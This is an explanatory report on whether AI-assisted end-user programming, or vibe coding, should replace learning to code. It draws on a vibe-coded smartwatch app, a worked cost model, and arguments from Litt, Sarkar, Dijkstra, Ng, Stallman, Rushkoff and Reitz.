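# Should AI-assisted end-user programming replace learning to code?

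## What it means to build software without learning to code

AI-assisted end-user programming means making software for one's own use by describing it in ordinary language to an AI system, which writes the code. For most of the history of computing, a person who wanted a program that nobody sold had to learn a programming language or find someone who knew one. This is no longer true of many small programs. People now disagree about whether non-specialists should still learn to code, which here means learning a programming language well enough to write, read and repair small programs unaided.

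### One app, step by step

Radochia (2026) describes a typical case in *I vibe-coded a Pebble Time 2 app*. Radochia writes for the technology site Android Authority, cannot program, and thinks he could never learn. He owns a Pebble Time 2, a smartwatch whose open-source operating system lets owners add their own programs. He wanted it to show news, weather, stock prices and sports results in the style of MSN Direct, a Microsoft service from the mid-2000s.

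He first talked the idea through with ChatGPT until he had clear written instructions. He gave those to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which his $20-a-month subscription already covered. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. Codex searched the web for what the old service looked like, including its fonts, and after some back-and-forth came close to the typeface Microsoft had used. After a few more requests, Codex had built an app with all four kinds of information and run it in an emulator, a program that imitates the watch on a computer, where it seemed to work.

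Codex had written source code, which is text in a programming language that a computer translates into instructions and carries out. Radochia judged the app by what it displayed, and he soon found faults. Stock prices did not refresh properly, and sports scores did not appear on the day of the game. The app could not simply copy results from a sports website, so he had to set up reliable data feeds for it. Each repair took several more requests, and he found that the AI could get stuck in a loop until someone stepped in. After many hours the app ran on his wrist, and he had been using it for a few days when he wrote the article.

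Programmers call that last step deployment, which means putting a program where it will run for its users. Radochia deployed only to his own watch, but a "deployed application" usually means a program that other people can reach, typically on the public internet. Deploying one can now take very little skill. Caswell, in *I used AI to build an app*, tells readers of Tom's Guide to drag a single file onto a hosting company's page, which puts the app online for free in about a minute.

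Verification is harder. It means finding out whether a program does what it should, including in cases nobody has seen yet. Anyone who knows that a game took place will notice a missing score, but a stock price that lags by twenty minutes is easy to overlook. Checking the watch on a normal trading day also doesn't show what the app does when the market closes for a holiday.

### End-user programming and vibe coding

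Radochia's app belongs to an old category, end-user programming. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines this as programming to get a program's result mainly for personal use. Its definition of "program" is broad enough to include a spreadsheet formula or a rule for sorting e-mail. Whether someone is doing end-user programming depends on their intent. A teacher who builds a spreadsheet to track test scores is doing it, and so is a developer with decades of experience who writes a bit of code to find a bug. A beginner who designs a web page for somebody else is not, because the page has to meet another person's needs.

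Ko and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. They see no clear line between a program for five people and one for fifty, but the more uses a program has, the more its maker must plan and test. A program can also move along that scale by accident, when something one person hacked together in private turns out to be useful to the whole office. Personal software, which people make for themselves or a few others they know, is near the private end. In *Software for One*, Waxman (2026) describes one such app, which turns a sleep consultant's plan for a baby into a live schedule. Its three users are Waxman, his wife and their nanny.

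"Vibe coding" is a much newer term for a way of working. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a very experienced programmer, coined it in a February 2025 post on X, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) reproduced within days. Karpathy described coding in which you "give in to the vibes, embrace exponentials, and forget that the code even exists". He dictated his requests aloud, accepted every change, and no longer read the diffs, the listings that show which lines have changed. He pasted error messages back without comment. If a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

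Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). He argued that a programmer who has reviewed the AI's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else is doing ordinary software development, even if the AI wrote the code. He wanted to keep the phrase for software whose maker has not reviewed the code, but he did not want it to become a term of abuse, because he liked the idea of millions of people building their own small tools. In a reply that Willison posted, Karpathy said that definitions would take time to settle and that he usually still looked at the code himself.

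The broad use of the term spread anyway. *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means* (Willison, 2025) complains about two forthcoming books with the phrase in their titles, one with "production-grade software" in its subtitle. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, proposes the term "agentic programming" for when people let an AI write all the code but still review it and care about its structure.

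Researchers have not settled on a definition of vibe coding either. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources published up to September 2026 and gives a two-level definition. At the minimum, a person states what is wanted mainly in natural language, and language models write and revise the code. The stricter form, which follows Karpathy, adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the program mainly by its behavior. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) uses the phrase "minimal review", which allows some reading of the code. By May 2026, even Willison, the chief defender of the boundary between vibe coding and agentic engineering, found it awkward. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admits that coding agents had become so reliable at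 routine work that he no longer read every line they wrote, even for software in serious use, and that he felt guilty about it.

Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for people who cannot program, because they have no way to review the code. This report therefore uses "vibe coding" in the strict sense, which means building software by prompting an AI and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. End-user programming with AI is broader. A biologist who has an AI write an analysis script for her own use, then reads it and corrects a line, is doing end-user programming but not vibe coding.

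### Earlier attempts to let everyone program

The hope that ordinary people would write programs is nearly as old as programming languages. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) quotes a description of COBOL, a business language from around 1960, as "an English language programming system" meant for people who did not program for a living. COBOL reads a little like English, but the writer still had to know the exact wording the machine would accept, and in practice professionals wrote most COBOL code.

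John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz designed the programming language BASIC at Dartmouth College in 1964 with students outside the sciences in mind. By the early 1980s, many home computers started up in BASIC. Spreadsheets, which reached personal computers with VisiCalc in 1979, attracted far more people, perhaps because writing a formula in a cell hardly feels like programming. Ko and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas or queries, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Spreadsheets also have a long record of formula errors.

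HyperCard, which Apple released for the Macintosh in 1987, let people build "stacks" of cards with buttons on them and script the buttons in a language close to English. Apple stopped selling it in 2004, and people still miss it. In 2020, the novelist Robin Sloan built a messaging app for his family. Four people downloaded it, which he considered a success. He spent a week on it, half of that on Apple's procedures for certifying an app. Waxman recounts that Sloan thought "some kind of modern, flexible HyperCard for iOS" would have cut the work to a day. Waxman believes that AI now provides what Sloan wanted.

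Each of these inventions required people to learn some formal notation, even if only a formula. Academic research on end-user programming mostly did the same. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) describes a field that taught people formal languages or made the languages easier. Scratch, for instance, is a children's language whose blocks fit together only in valid ways. Some researchers tried to reduce the need for code, as with Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that works out a formula from examples of the result. Even there, the designers later found reason to show users some of the formulas. Sarkar argued that generative AI opened the possibility of programming without any formal language, and so left researchers asking what the field's purpose was.

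The campaigns of the 2010s, by contrast, tried to teach everyone some programming. At the start of 2012 the teaching site Codecademy invited the public to spend the year learning to code, and Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, promised to join in. Code.org, a non-profit that began in 2013, took an "Hour of Code" to schools around the world. In 2014 England put programming into its national curriculum from the age of five, and in 2016 President Obama announced a plan called Computer Science for All. Supporters called coding a new literacy and also talked a good deal about jobs.

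Critics thought the slogan confused a tool with the problems it might solve. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, answered Bloomberg in May 2012 with a blog post asking people please not to learn to code. He wrote that he would no more urge everyone to learn programming than urge everyone to learn plumbing. In 2026, the commentator Matthew Yglesias said that after five months he no longer wanted to vibe code and would rather pay software companies for good products. Willison sympathized and also compared programming to plumbing, saying that he could plumb his own house if he watched enough videos but would rather hire a plumber.

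### The tools and their users by late 2026

In a February 2026 post, reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy recalled that the models of a year earlier were weak enough that people mostly used vibe coding for fun, demos and throwaway projects. Some non-programmers got further even in 2025. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* (2025), gave one paragraph of plain English to two competing tools, kept the version he preferred, and was managing his tasks with it by the third day. Blashki, a family doctor in Melbourne, reports in *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps* (2025) that most of the ten took two or three days each to make with Replit's agent, and that things broke a lot.

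By the following autumn the work could go more smoothly, though how easy the tools seem still depends a good deal on the user and the task. *Vibe coding, one year later* (Scheinfeldt, 2026) describes three apps built with Anthropic's Claude: a log for swimming and gym sessions, a recipe box, and a notebook that doubles as a to-do list. Eleven months earlier, building a scheduling app with Claude had taken much more back-and-forth. This time Scheinfeldt said what was wanted and Claude built it, without anyone looking at the code. Scheinfeldt still had to set up folders, an online repository for the code and a hosting service. Those are small chores for someone with years of experience in digital humanities projects, but they might stop a newcomer. Radochia, who wrote a month earlier, lacked that background, had live data feeds to connect, and needed hours of testing and repair.

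The large estimates of how many people build software this way come from the companies that sell the tools. Lovable, which builds web applications from descriptions, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day as of early 2026, according to Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. Replit reports a community of more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has claimed that 75% of them never write a line of code; Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite both figures. Such counts may include people who signed up once and left. Lovable's numbers average one new application per user every eighty days, which would fit a minority of active users and many idle accounts. Neither company's total includes people who work with Codex or Claude, as Radochia and Scheinfeldt did.

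Only some of these programs reach the public. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI had written almost entirely. Of the 8,695 web applications among them, 984, or about 11%, were running where anyone could visit them. The sample came from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so it misses private projects, which probably make up most personal software. Still, if the same share of Lovable's reported output were public, about 11,000 new public programs would appear every day.

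### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether AI-assisted programming should replace learning to code often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether a person with a single project, such as an app for a watch, needs to learn programming before building it. That depends on the app, whom it could harm, and how well its maker can check it. Willison is happy for anyone to vibe code a tool whose bugs would hurt only its maker, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people.

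Radochia's watch app is little evidence about whether schools should teach everyone to program. Schools don't know which pupils will ever want to build software, and they may have other reasons to teach programming, such as helping children understand the machines around them. Every child could benefit from learning some programming even if no adult needs a course before making a small tool. It is also possible that most children can do without it, but that anyone who builds something for a clinic or a club should study first.

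Whether programming will remain a job is a separate question. Willison expects it to, because the tools multiply what an experienced engineer can do and producing software remains very hard. Whether or not he is right, a doctor or a teacher still has to decide whether to spend a winter learning Python. The subject here is the choice that individuals and schools face, and the job market is discussed only where an argument depends on it.

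## The case for building without learning first

The main argument for building software without first learning to code is that people should be able to change the tools they depend on, and most of them will never become programmers. Alan Kay, a computer scientist who helped invent the graphical personal computer, wrote in 1984 that people now wanted to "edit our tools as we have previously edited our documents". Anyone who can type can move a paragraph in a letter, but moving a button in the word processor takes a programmer, usually one who works for the company that sells it.

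### Tools that people can change

Litt (2023), in *Malleable software in the age of LLMs*, quotes Kay and asks what has kept the wish from being fulfilled. Litt thinks that earlier end-user programming systems all got stuck at the step from a rough idea to formal code that a machine can run, and that each helped only up to a certain complexity. He designs such systems himself and met this difficulty with Wildcard, which let people rearrange a website through a spreadsheet, for instance to sort the articles on a news page and add reading times. Users still had to write small formulas, and for each website a programmer had to write code that pulled its contents into the spreadsheet.

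He argued that language models were removing the obstacle. He expected ordinary users to have an AI write and run scripts for them dozens of times a day. He also expected them to make whole applications for a single task and to ask for changes to software they already had.

Two years later, *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, described what people lose when they can't make such changes. One of the four co-authors had worked on a team that tracked its work with index cards taped to a wall. When the team wanted a special zone for some of the cards, it put up more tape. It later moved to a web-based tracker so that remote colleagues could take part, but the tracker couldn't show a special zone, so the team gave up that part of its routine. The essay also draws on the doctor and writer Atul Gawande, who describes physicians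 filling in pointless boxes that they used to skip on paper. One neurosurgeon got round this by working with a hospital IT analyst to build a faster screen for neurosurgery visits.

Few people have an analyst on hand. A software company can't tailor its product to every department of every hospital either, because the product would become bloated. Litt and colleagues conclude that the further someone's needs are from the average, the more customization is worth compared with professional polish. They call their goal malleable software, which anyone can adapt to their needs with very little effort.

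Litt and colleagues don't think AI coding is enough to let people adapt their software. Even if every computer user could write perfect code, most people still couldn't change the closed applications they use every day, and the new applications they made would not share data with the old ones. Litt and colleagues compare adding AI to today's software to "bringing a talented sous chef to a food court", where the chef has no kitchen to work in. Radochia could add an app to his watch because Pebble's operating system is open. Codex could have done much less for him on a closed watch.

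Closed applications seriously limit how much control AI gives people, but this is not a reason to learn to code, because they shut out skilled programmers too. If anything, it suggests putting effort into more open software before more programming lessons.

These writers still want people to learn how their tools work. Litt and colleagues borrow the idea of a "gentle slope" from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and collaborators, in which each small increase in what a person can change should require only a little new learning. In a spreadsheet, for example, a newcomer changes a number, then some formatting, then a formula, and may never go further. Litt uses a 1990 example from the researchers Bonnie Nardi and James Miller, in which a finance chief called Betty builds her own spreadsheets and asks Buzz, a colleague who knows more, for the occasional difficult formula. Litt would like an AI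 to write those formulas instead of Buzz and also explain them, so that Betty needs less help over time. He contrasts this with a person who only chats with an AI and remains completely dependent on it. In this version of the argument, people learn after they start building, and only as much as their work requires.

### Whether non-programmers still need code

Sarkar examines the same prospect more skeptically. His "generative shift hypothesis" is that generative AI will greatly widen what end-user programmers do, in three ways. People will build more elaborate automation where they already program, as in spreadsheets (intensification). They will start programming where they rarely did before, for example to move data between applications (extensification). They will also program more often, because each attempt takes so little effort (acceleration). Sarkar assumed the hypothesis for the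 sake of argument and did not test it. Lovable's reported 100,000 new applications a day would fit the predicted acceleration, though a company's count of applications started is weak evidence of how many stay in use.

Sarkar considered why people who are not programmers might still have a use for code if the shift happens, and asked whether better AI would remove each reason. The most obvious reason was that the models of 2023 made mistakes. When asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, one model wrote code that counted the games the city had hosted. Someone who could read the code might have noticed the words "Host City" in it. Today's coding agents seldom fail at anything so simple, as Sarkar expected. He also expected people to ask for more as the tools improved, so there would always be requests at the edge of what AI could do. But he doubted that knowing some code would help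 much with those requests, because a problem too hard for a future model would probably be too hard for an amateur as well.

Other reasons concern what people get out of writing code. It lets them control how a task is done as well as the result, so they can, for instance, avoid looking up private data that the task doesn't need. A detailed enough prompt can give them some of this control. Writing code also goes with a sense of agency, the feeling of making things happen oneself. Sarkar cites experiments in which a computer helped people steer a mouse cursor. Beyond a certain amount of help, they felt less in charge, even though they still chose where the cursor ended up. But someone who gets a working tool from an AI may feel more capable overall than someone who could never have built it.

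People who have programmed also tend to notice which of their tasks a computer could take over. Sarkar calls this "awareness of the possible", and it matters because nobody asks an AI to automate a task they think only a person can do. He thought AI systems might themselves learn to suggest tasks to automate.

Sarkar expected the problem of trust to last longer, and he did not think better models alone would solve it. A spreadsheet user who sees the function SUM in a formula knows that the total is right, because Microsoft or Google wrote and checked that function. An AI's explanation in English gives no such assurance, since it can be wrong too. But a person can recognize SUM without being able to write a program. The need to inspect a result is a reason to show people something exact that they can read, and learning to read it takes far less study than learning to write code unaided.

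Sarkar comes close to saying that many people can do without code. He cites the proverb about teaching a man to fish and asks whether the lesson is still worth giving to someone who can have fish whenever he likes. Understanding is part of the purpose for students and professionals, but end-user programmers mostly want to finish a task. Research has found that they are content with a faulty program if they can correct the remaining errors by hand.

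### Counting the hours

People made this kind of calculation long before AI. Blackwell, in *First Steps in Programming* (2002), set out a model of it called attention investment. Writing a program takes concentration now and may save concentration later. Blackwell names four quantities:

- The cost is the attention it takes to get the work done.
- The investment is the attention a person spends in the hope of a reward.
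- The pay-off is the reduction in future cost.
- The risk is the chance that no pay-off comes, or that the attempt creates extra work.

Blackwell's test case is a document with a repeatedly misspelled word. Fixing each instance by hand is dull but safe. A search-and-replace command is quicker in a long document, but it may alter words that were correct or miss a capitalized instance of the misspelling. In a short document, the writer does best to fix the word by hand. Blackwell also describes people who stayed up late to press "record" on a video recorder because they didn't trust themselves to program it, or couldn't be bothered to learn how. Their choice made sense given their experience with the machine, even if an engineer might find it irrational.

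For someone deciding whether to build a tool, the investment has several parts. Measured in hours, the tool is worth building when

**time saved > learning + building + upkeep + (chance of a serious error × hours the error would cost)**

The figures in this example are invented. A freelance translator spends 15 minutes a week entering invoices and expenses, or 13 hours a year. Learning to code so that she could automate this would take her 150 hours. Even if the program then took no time to build, it would need eleven and a half years to save her that much time, which is too long to justify learning to code for this chore alone.

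Now suppose she has an AI build the tool and uses it for three years, which saves her 39 hours. She spends 6 hours building it and 4 hours a year repairing it, 18 in all, so she gains 21 hours. If she could code, the building and repairs would take 3 fewer hours in total, and she would gain 24. At 3 hours saved per program, she would have to make 50 programs to recover her 150 hours of study, which would take ten years at five programs a year.

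These sums leave out errors. Suppose the tool has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake she won't notice, such as the wrong tax rate on foreign invoices, and knowing how to code would cut that chance to 2%.

| What a hidden error would cost | Hours gained without knowing code | Hours gained knowing code | Programs before 150 hours of study pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 24 | 50 |
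| 200 hours | 11 | 20 | 17 |
| 1,000 hours | −29, so better not to build | 4 | 38 |

With a 200-hour error, the translator's expected loss is 10 hours if she can't code and 4 hours if she can. Knowing code is then worth 9 hours per program, so she recovers the time spent studying after 17 programs instead of 50. Of the cases in the table, this one favors learning the most.

The case for study becomes weaker when an error would lose the translator 1,000 hours, because she can choose not to build the tool. Building it without study would now lose her 29 hours on average, so she should go on entering her invoices by hand. Compared with that, being able to code would save her only 4 hours per program. If she would have built the tool anyway, study would save her 33 hours per program and make up for the time it took after five programs. But she can save 29 of those 33 hours without studying, by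 continuing to enter the invoices by hand.

The translator could also ask for help, as Betty does. If a friend who programs could cut the chance of an error to 2% with a two-hour check, she would gain 15 hours instead of 11 in the 200-hour case, even after subtracting the friend's two hours.

The result depends heavily on the invented probabilities, and people are bad at estimating how likely they are to miss a mistake. Hours are also only a rough measure of attention, which is what Blackwell wanted to measure. An hour of waiting for a coding agent takes less attention than an hour of studying Python, and some people enjoy studying it. Sarkar asks what happens to the model once automating a task takes almost no effort, and suggests that people might then decide mainly by whether they trust the result and feel in charge of it. The invented figures also suggest this, because the risk of a hidden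 error makes up a larger share of the total as the hours for building and repair shrink.

### Prompting as the next programming language

Another argument for skipping the code is that programmers have long been moving further from the workings of the machine, and prompting may be the next step. Lerner, who has taught programming, mostly Python, for more than thirty years, makes this argument in *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?* (2026). Engineers had to cut wires and solder parts to change what the earliest computers did. Later they could write instructions as ones and zeros, and then in assembly language, which gave each basic operation of the machine a short name. Languages such as Fortran and C let programmers define their own operations and give them readable names, and a program called a compiler translated the text for the machine. Python and similar languages,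 which many serious programmers dismissed as mere "scripting languages", went further and took over chores such as managing the computer's memory.

Each step was an abstraction, a way of handling many details as one idea. Lerner compares this to the work of a traffic planner, who thinks about cars and would get nowhere by thinking about every part inside them. After each step, more people could program, and they could take on larger problems. Lerner says that in about a year of coding with AI he has not defined a single data structure, and that he gets more done with fewer bugs. Hardly anyone now learns assembly language before Python. By the same reasoning, a beginner could skip Python and start with prompts.

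Lerner's own year is weak evidence for that, because he brought three decades of experience to it. Gross (2026), in *Yes, and*, rejects the comparison itself and tells his students at Montana State University to write their own code. He points out that compilers are predictable, so a programmer who writes a loop in C can say fairly well what machine instructions it will produce. Nobody can predict the result of a prompt that well, and the same prompt may produce a different program tomorrow. Gross adds that high-level languages removed a lot of accidental complexity, which is difficulty that comes from the tools rather than the problem. AI can put it back by taking shortcuts or choosing an unsuitable approach, and people who can't read the code have no way to tell.

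The unpredictability affects only the translation from English into code. Once written, the program is ordinary code and will usually treat the same input the same way next week. But the translation happens again whenever the user asks for a change, so a request to fix the sports scores might also break the stock prices. Careful users can keep a copy of the last version that worked.

A harder problem for the comparison is that programmers can ignore assembly language only because somebody else has checked the translation. C has a written definition, and compiler makers test their compilers against it. An English sentence has no such definition, so only its writer can say whether the program does what they meant.

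In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that everyday language is a poor way to instruct computers. Giving the machine more of the work would not necessarily leave people with less, he wrote, because a badly chosen way of communicating can increase the work for both. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and the modern civilized world could emerge only thanks to the formal symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Symbols follow a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense, whereas it is easy to write an English sentence whose nonsense nobody notices. Dijkstra saw formal notation as a help rather than a burden, because it lets schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

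A small example shows what he was worried about. Someone asks for an app that warns them when they have spent "more than usual" this week. "Usual" could mean the average of the past month or the past year, holidays might or might not count, and the week could start on Sunday or Monday. A person writing the code has to decide each of these points because the program won't run until they are specified. A user who has an AI write the code may never find out that these decisions were needed.

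Litt replies that people don't have to get everything right in one go. He considers a joke popular with programmers short-sighted. The joke is that thanks to AI nobody will need to write code any more, only exact and complete specifications of what the computer should do, which is what code is. A language model can ask the user questions, fill in gaps with common sense and revise the program when the user objects to the result. Programmers who write code by hand also find out what they want by trying things.

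Tests address another part of the objection. A user who can't read code can still supply cases with known answers, such as three weeks of spending that should trigger the warning and three that should not. An agent can rerun those cases after every change, so it matters less that the translation is unpredictable. But people write tests for the cases they have thought of, and the misunderstanding may be about a case they never considered.

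Stronger agents also guess better. By May 2026, even a programmer as careful as Willison had stopped reading every line. But even the best agent has to ask or guess whether this user thinks of Sunday as the start of the week. Litt admits that a novice is more likely than a programmer to be confused by a failure or to miss it altogether, but he answers that people already rely on spreadsheets full of errors and get by.

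Dijkstra's essay ends with the suspicion that machines programmed in everyday language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". Such machines were difficult to make, but Radochia used one to get his watch app without writing any formal notation. Dijkstra was right that somebody must settle the details, but he did not foresee that a machine could settle most of them acceptably and write the formal text itself. That is good enough for a tool whose faults are easy to see and fix, but it is a poor basis for the translator's tax calculation, where a wrong guess could go unnoticed for three years.

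### Easier coding as a reason to learn

The computer scientist Andrew Ng starts from the same history as Lerner and concludes that more people should learn to code. In the 1960s, when the move from punched cards to keyboards was making programming much easier, the future Nobel laureate Herbert Simon predicted that the occupation of programmer was more likely to die out than to become all-powerful. Programming kept getting easier, and many more people took it up. Ng's *Learn the Language of Software* (2025) describes telling people not to learn to code because AI will do the work as "some of the worst career advice ever given."

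Ng believes that knowing some code helps scientists, marketers and recruiters, as well as professional programmers, tell an AI much more precisely what they want. His evidence comes from using Midjourney, an AI image generator, to make background images for a course. Ng's own prompts produced poor images, but a collaborator who had studied art history got what he wanted by naming the style, palette and artists he had in mind.

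Ng runs a company that sells courses, and the letter advertises one of them, but his argument is still worth answering. Easier coding makes learning quicker, as he says, but it can also reduce the time that knowing code saves. In the translator's case, a better course might cut her study from 150 hours to 75. If knowing code still saved her 3 hours per program, she would break even after 25 programs instead of 50. But if better agents meanwhile cut that saving to 1 hour, she would need 75. We can't tell from the history of punched cards whether study time or the saving per program will fall faster, because everyone who used a keyboard terminal still had to write the program.

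Ng also concludes more from the story about the pictures than it supports. His collaborator knew how to describe paintings, which is different from being able to paint. Someone might likewise write better prompts because they know what a database is, or that time zones cause trouble, without being able to write a loop. Ng asks only that people "learn enough coding to use AI-assisted coding tools effectively". That may be much less than writing small programs unaided, and it is close to what Litt hopes Betty will pick up as she goes.

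### When the AI simply does the task

People often need only a result, but all these arguments rest on the assumption that they need a program. Search engines raised a similar issue when they began to answer questions directly instead of listing pages to read, which Martin Potthast and colleagues named "the dilemma of the direct answer" in 2021. The searcher saves effort but sees less of the evidence. Sarkar applies the idea to programming. People write many scripts for a single job, such as cleaning up a list of addresses, and then throw them away. An AI can now clean the list itself, but the user still has to check whether the list is right, and has no tested script to run if the same job comes up again.

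The personal agents of 2026 do this with everyday errands. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for Pro subscribers in September. On December 2 it opened them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. Meta has a rival called Muse, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says a Dot can notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or spot a scheduling clash at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. These examples are advertising, so they show what the product is for, not how reliably it works. Still, a volunteer organizer who might have vibe coded a shift planner in the spring could by December hand the shifts to an agent without thinking about software at all.

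People will probably still want programs for things they look at many times a day or want to adjust by hand. Litt made this point in 2023 about a demonstration in which ChatGPT cut the first five seconds from a video. On a phone, people can already drag the edge of the clip to the right place, which is faster than typing a request to cut 4.8 seconds instead. Waxman, his wife and their nanny need a schedule that all three can see at a glance, and Radochia wanted the news on his wrist. A program is also better when the same rule must apply every time, as with the translator's taxes, because she can test it once on old invoices and then leave it alone.

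An agent that does each errand from scratch can make a new mistake each time. OpenAI has users approve some steps, such as a refund request or a purchase, which they can judge without knowing any code. Other errands are harder to check. For example, OpenAI suggests that a Dot can watch several websites for apartments that suit the user's budget and tastes. The user can look at every apartment it lists, but can't tell from the list which ones it left out.

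## The hacker ethic and the duty to understand one's tools

The translator's calculation covers only what a program's owner gains or loses from it. Many programmers think that anyone who makes software has a duty to understand it, and some trace this duty to the hacker ethic. "Hacker" here has its older meaning of a person who loves exploring and improving machines.

### Levy's hackers at MIT

In *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, Levy (1984) traces the hacker ethic to the Tech Model Railroad Club, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the late 1950s. The club had a train layout that almost filled a room. Some members painted trains and built scenery, while others cared about the wires and switches under the table, which came largely from donated telephone equipment. Peter Samson, who joined in 1958, looked underneath and vowed to find out how it all worked.

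Students like Samson also wanted to use MIT's computers directly. Users of the IBM 704 could not touch it. They handed punched cards to operators and waited hours or days for the results. A smaller machine, the TX-0, let one person sit at the console, watch a program crash and look for the fault on the spot. The hackers often worked on it in the middle of the night, when nobody else had booked it.

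They never wrote their principles down or debated them much. Levy worked them out from how the hackers behaved:

- Access to computers, and to anything else that might teach people how the world works, should be unlimited.
- Information should be free.
- Hackers should mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
- People should judge hackers by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
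- People can create art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can change people's lives for the better.

Levy attached to the first principle what he called the hands-on imperative, the belief that people learn essential lessons about systems, and about the world, by taking things apart, seeing how they work and using that knowledge to make something new. His hackers applied this well beyond computers, and hated driving because they couldn't open the control boxes and fix the timing of traffic lights.

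### The freedom to study a program

Richard Stallman was a programmer at MIT's AI Lab in the 1970s. On the GNU Project website, he recalls that anyone there who saw an interesting program could ask for its source code, then read it, change it or reuse parts of it. That way of working later collapsed, and in 1983 he started the free software movement to bring it back. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study how it works and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions.

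Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, gives the reason for understanding one's tools: "If the users don't control the program, the program controls the users." But he treats studying a program as a right that people may choose not to use. He also wants users to have control as a group. If a program spies on people, one user who can read the code may remove the spying and share the repaired copy with everyone else, including people who never learn to code.

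AI lets many more people use the freedom to change a program, since the owner of an open program can now ask a coding agent to change it. Stallman would probably have a reservation, because the best-known coding agents depend on models that run on their makers' servers. He objects to having someone else's server do one's computing, since whoever runs the server controls the work.

### Program or be programmed

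The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2010) went further than Stallman and wanted everyone to learn to program. In *Program or Be Programmed*, he argued that most people stay one step behind whenever a new medium arrives. The alphabet could have produced a society of readers, but most ancient Israelites listened while a rabbi read to them. Printing produced many readers but few published writers. Now ordinary people write online "while our techno-elite programs". He argued that people who can't program are limited to the abilities programmers have chosen to give them, and often don't notice what the software is designed to make them do.

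Design Observer's *From Easter Island to Three Mile Island* (2010) opens its reply to Rushkoff by noting that people can drive to work without knowing how a combustion engine works. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because drivers choose where they are going, while the user of a news feed may have no idea why a particular story came up. But learning Python would hardly help the user find out, since the company keeps its ranking code private, and it would probably be more useful to know that the company sells advertising.

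Rushkoff seems to agree. In Gizmodo's *Douglas Rushkoff Knows He Fucked Up*, he complains that readers turned the book into "a 'learn to code' thing". He still thinks people should know something about how technology works, but he says he was arguing for the liberal arts and for thinking critically about digital media.

In 2010 people had to know how to program to make programs, so Rushkoff had no need to separate knowing how to program from making programs. Someone who vibe codes a news app does gain control, because she can decide to leave out celebrity gossip. But the AI agent may pick the news sources without her noticing.

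### Reitz's argument against prompting alone

Kenneth Reitz, a programmer with twenty years' experience, applies Levy's ethic to AI. Reitz (2026), in *The Hacker Ethic and the Vibe Coder*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People can feel responsible for a system only if they understand it.
2. They come to understand systems through hands-on work, such as tracing why a program crashed.
3. Prompting an AI skips that work.
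4. So people who only prompt gain power over others without the sense of responsibility that used to come with it.

The power he has in mind is considerable. A web app that someone makes in an afternoon may collect personal data, store passwords and take payments, and each of these can hurt people if the maker is careless. Reitz does not oppose AI, which he uses every day, and he is glad that more people can build things. He wants experienced developers to teach the newcomers four things:

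- where their code runs, including whose server it is on and whose data it handles
- what information is, since "every database is someone's life reduced to rows"
- how to read code, even if they don't write every line
- the history of the hacker ethic

He adds a rule: "If you can't audit it, you shouldn't deploy it."

Three of these lessons need no programming. If they work, people can develop a sense of responsibility without late nights of debugging, and the second premise is too strong.

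Reitz also adds care for users to the hacker ethic. Nothing on Levy's list is about protecting the people who use a program, and Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, sums up the ethic as free information, mistrust of authority, merit, and a belief in computers as a source of beauty and a better world. The addition may be a good one, but it needs its own defense.

### How much a responsible maker has to know

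Reitz writes about feeling responsible, but people can be to blame for harm they never felt responsible for. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about what people must know before others can fairly blame them. In its main example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Philosophers have proposed that John must know what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what might result and (some say) that he could do something else, but none proposes that he must know how the motor works.

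If John thought the button was a light switch, he may have an excuse. But most philosophers would not excuse him if he had thrown away the instruction booklet or failed to read a warning sign above the button, because he would then be to blame for his ignorance.

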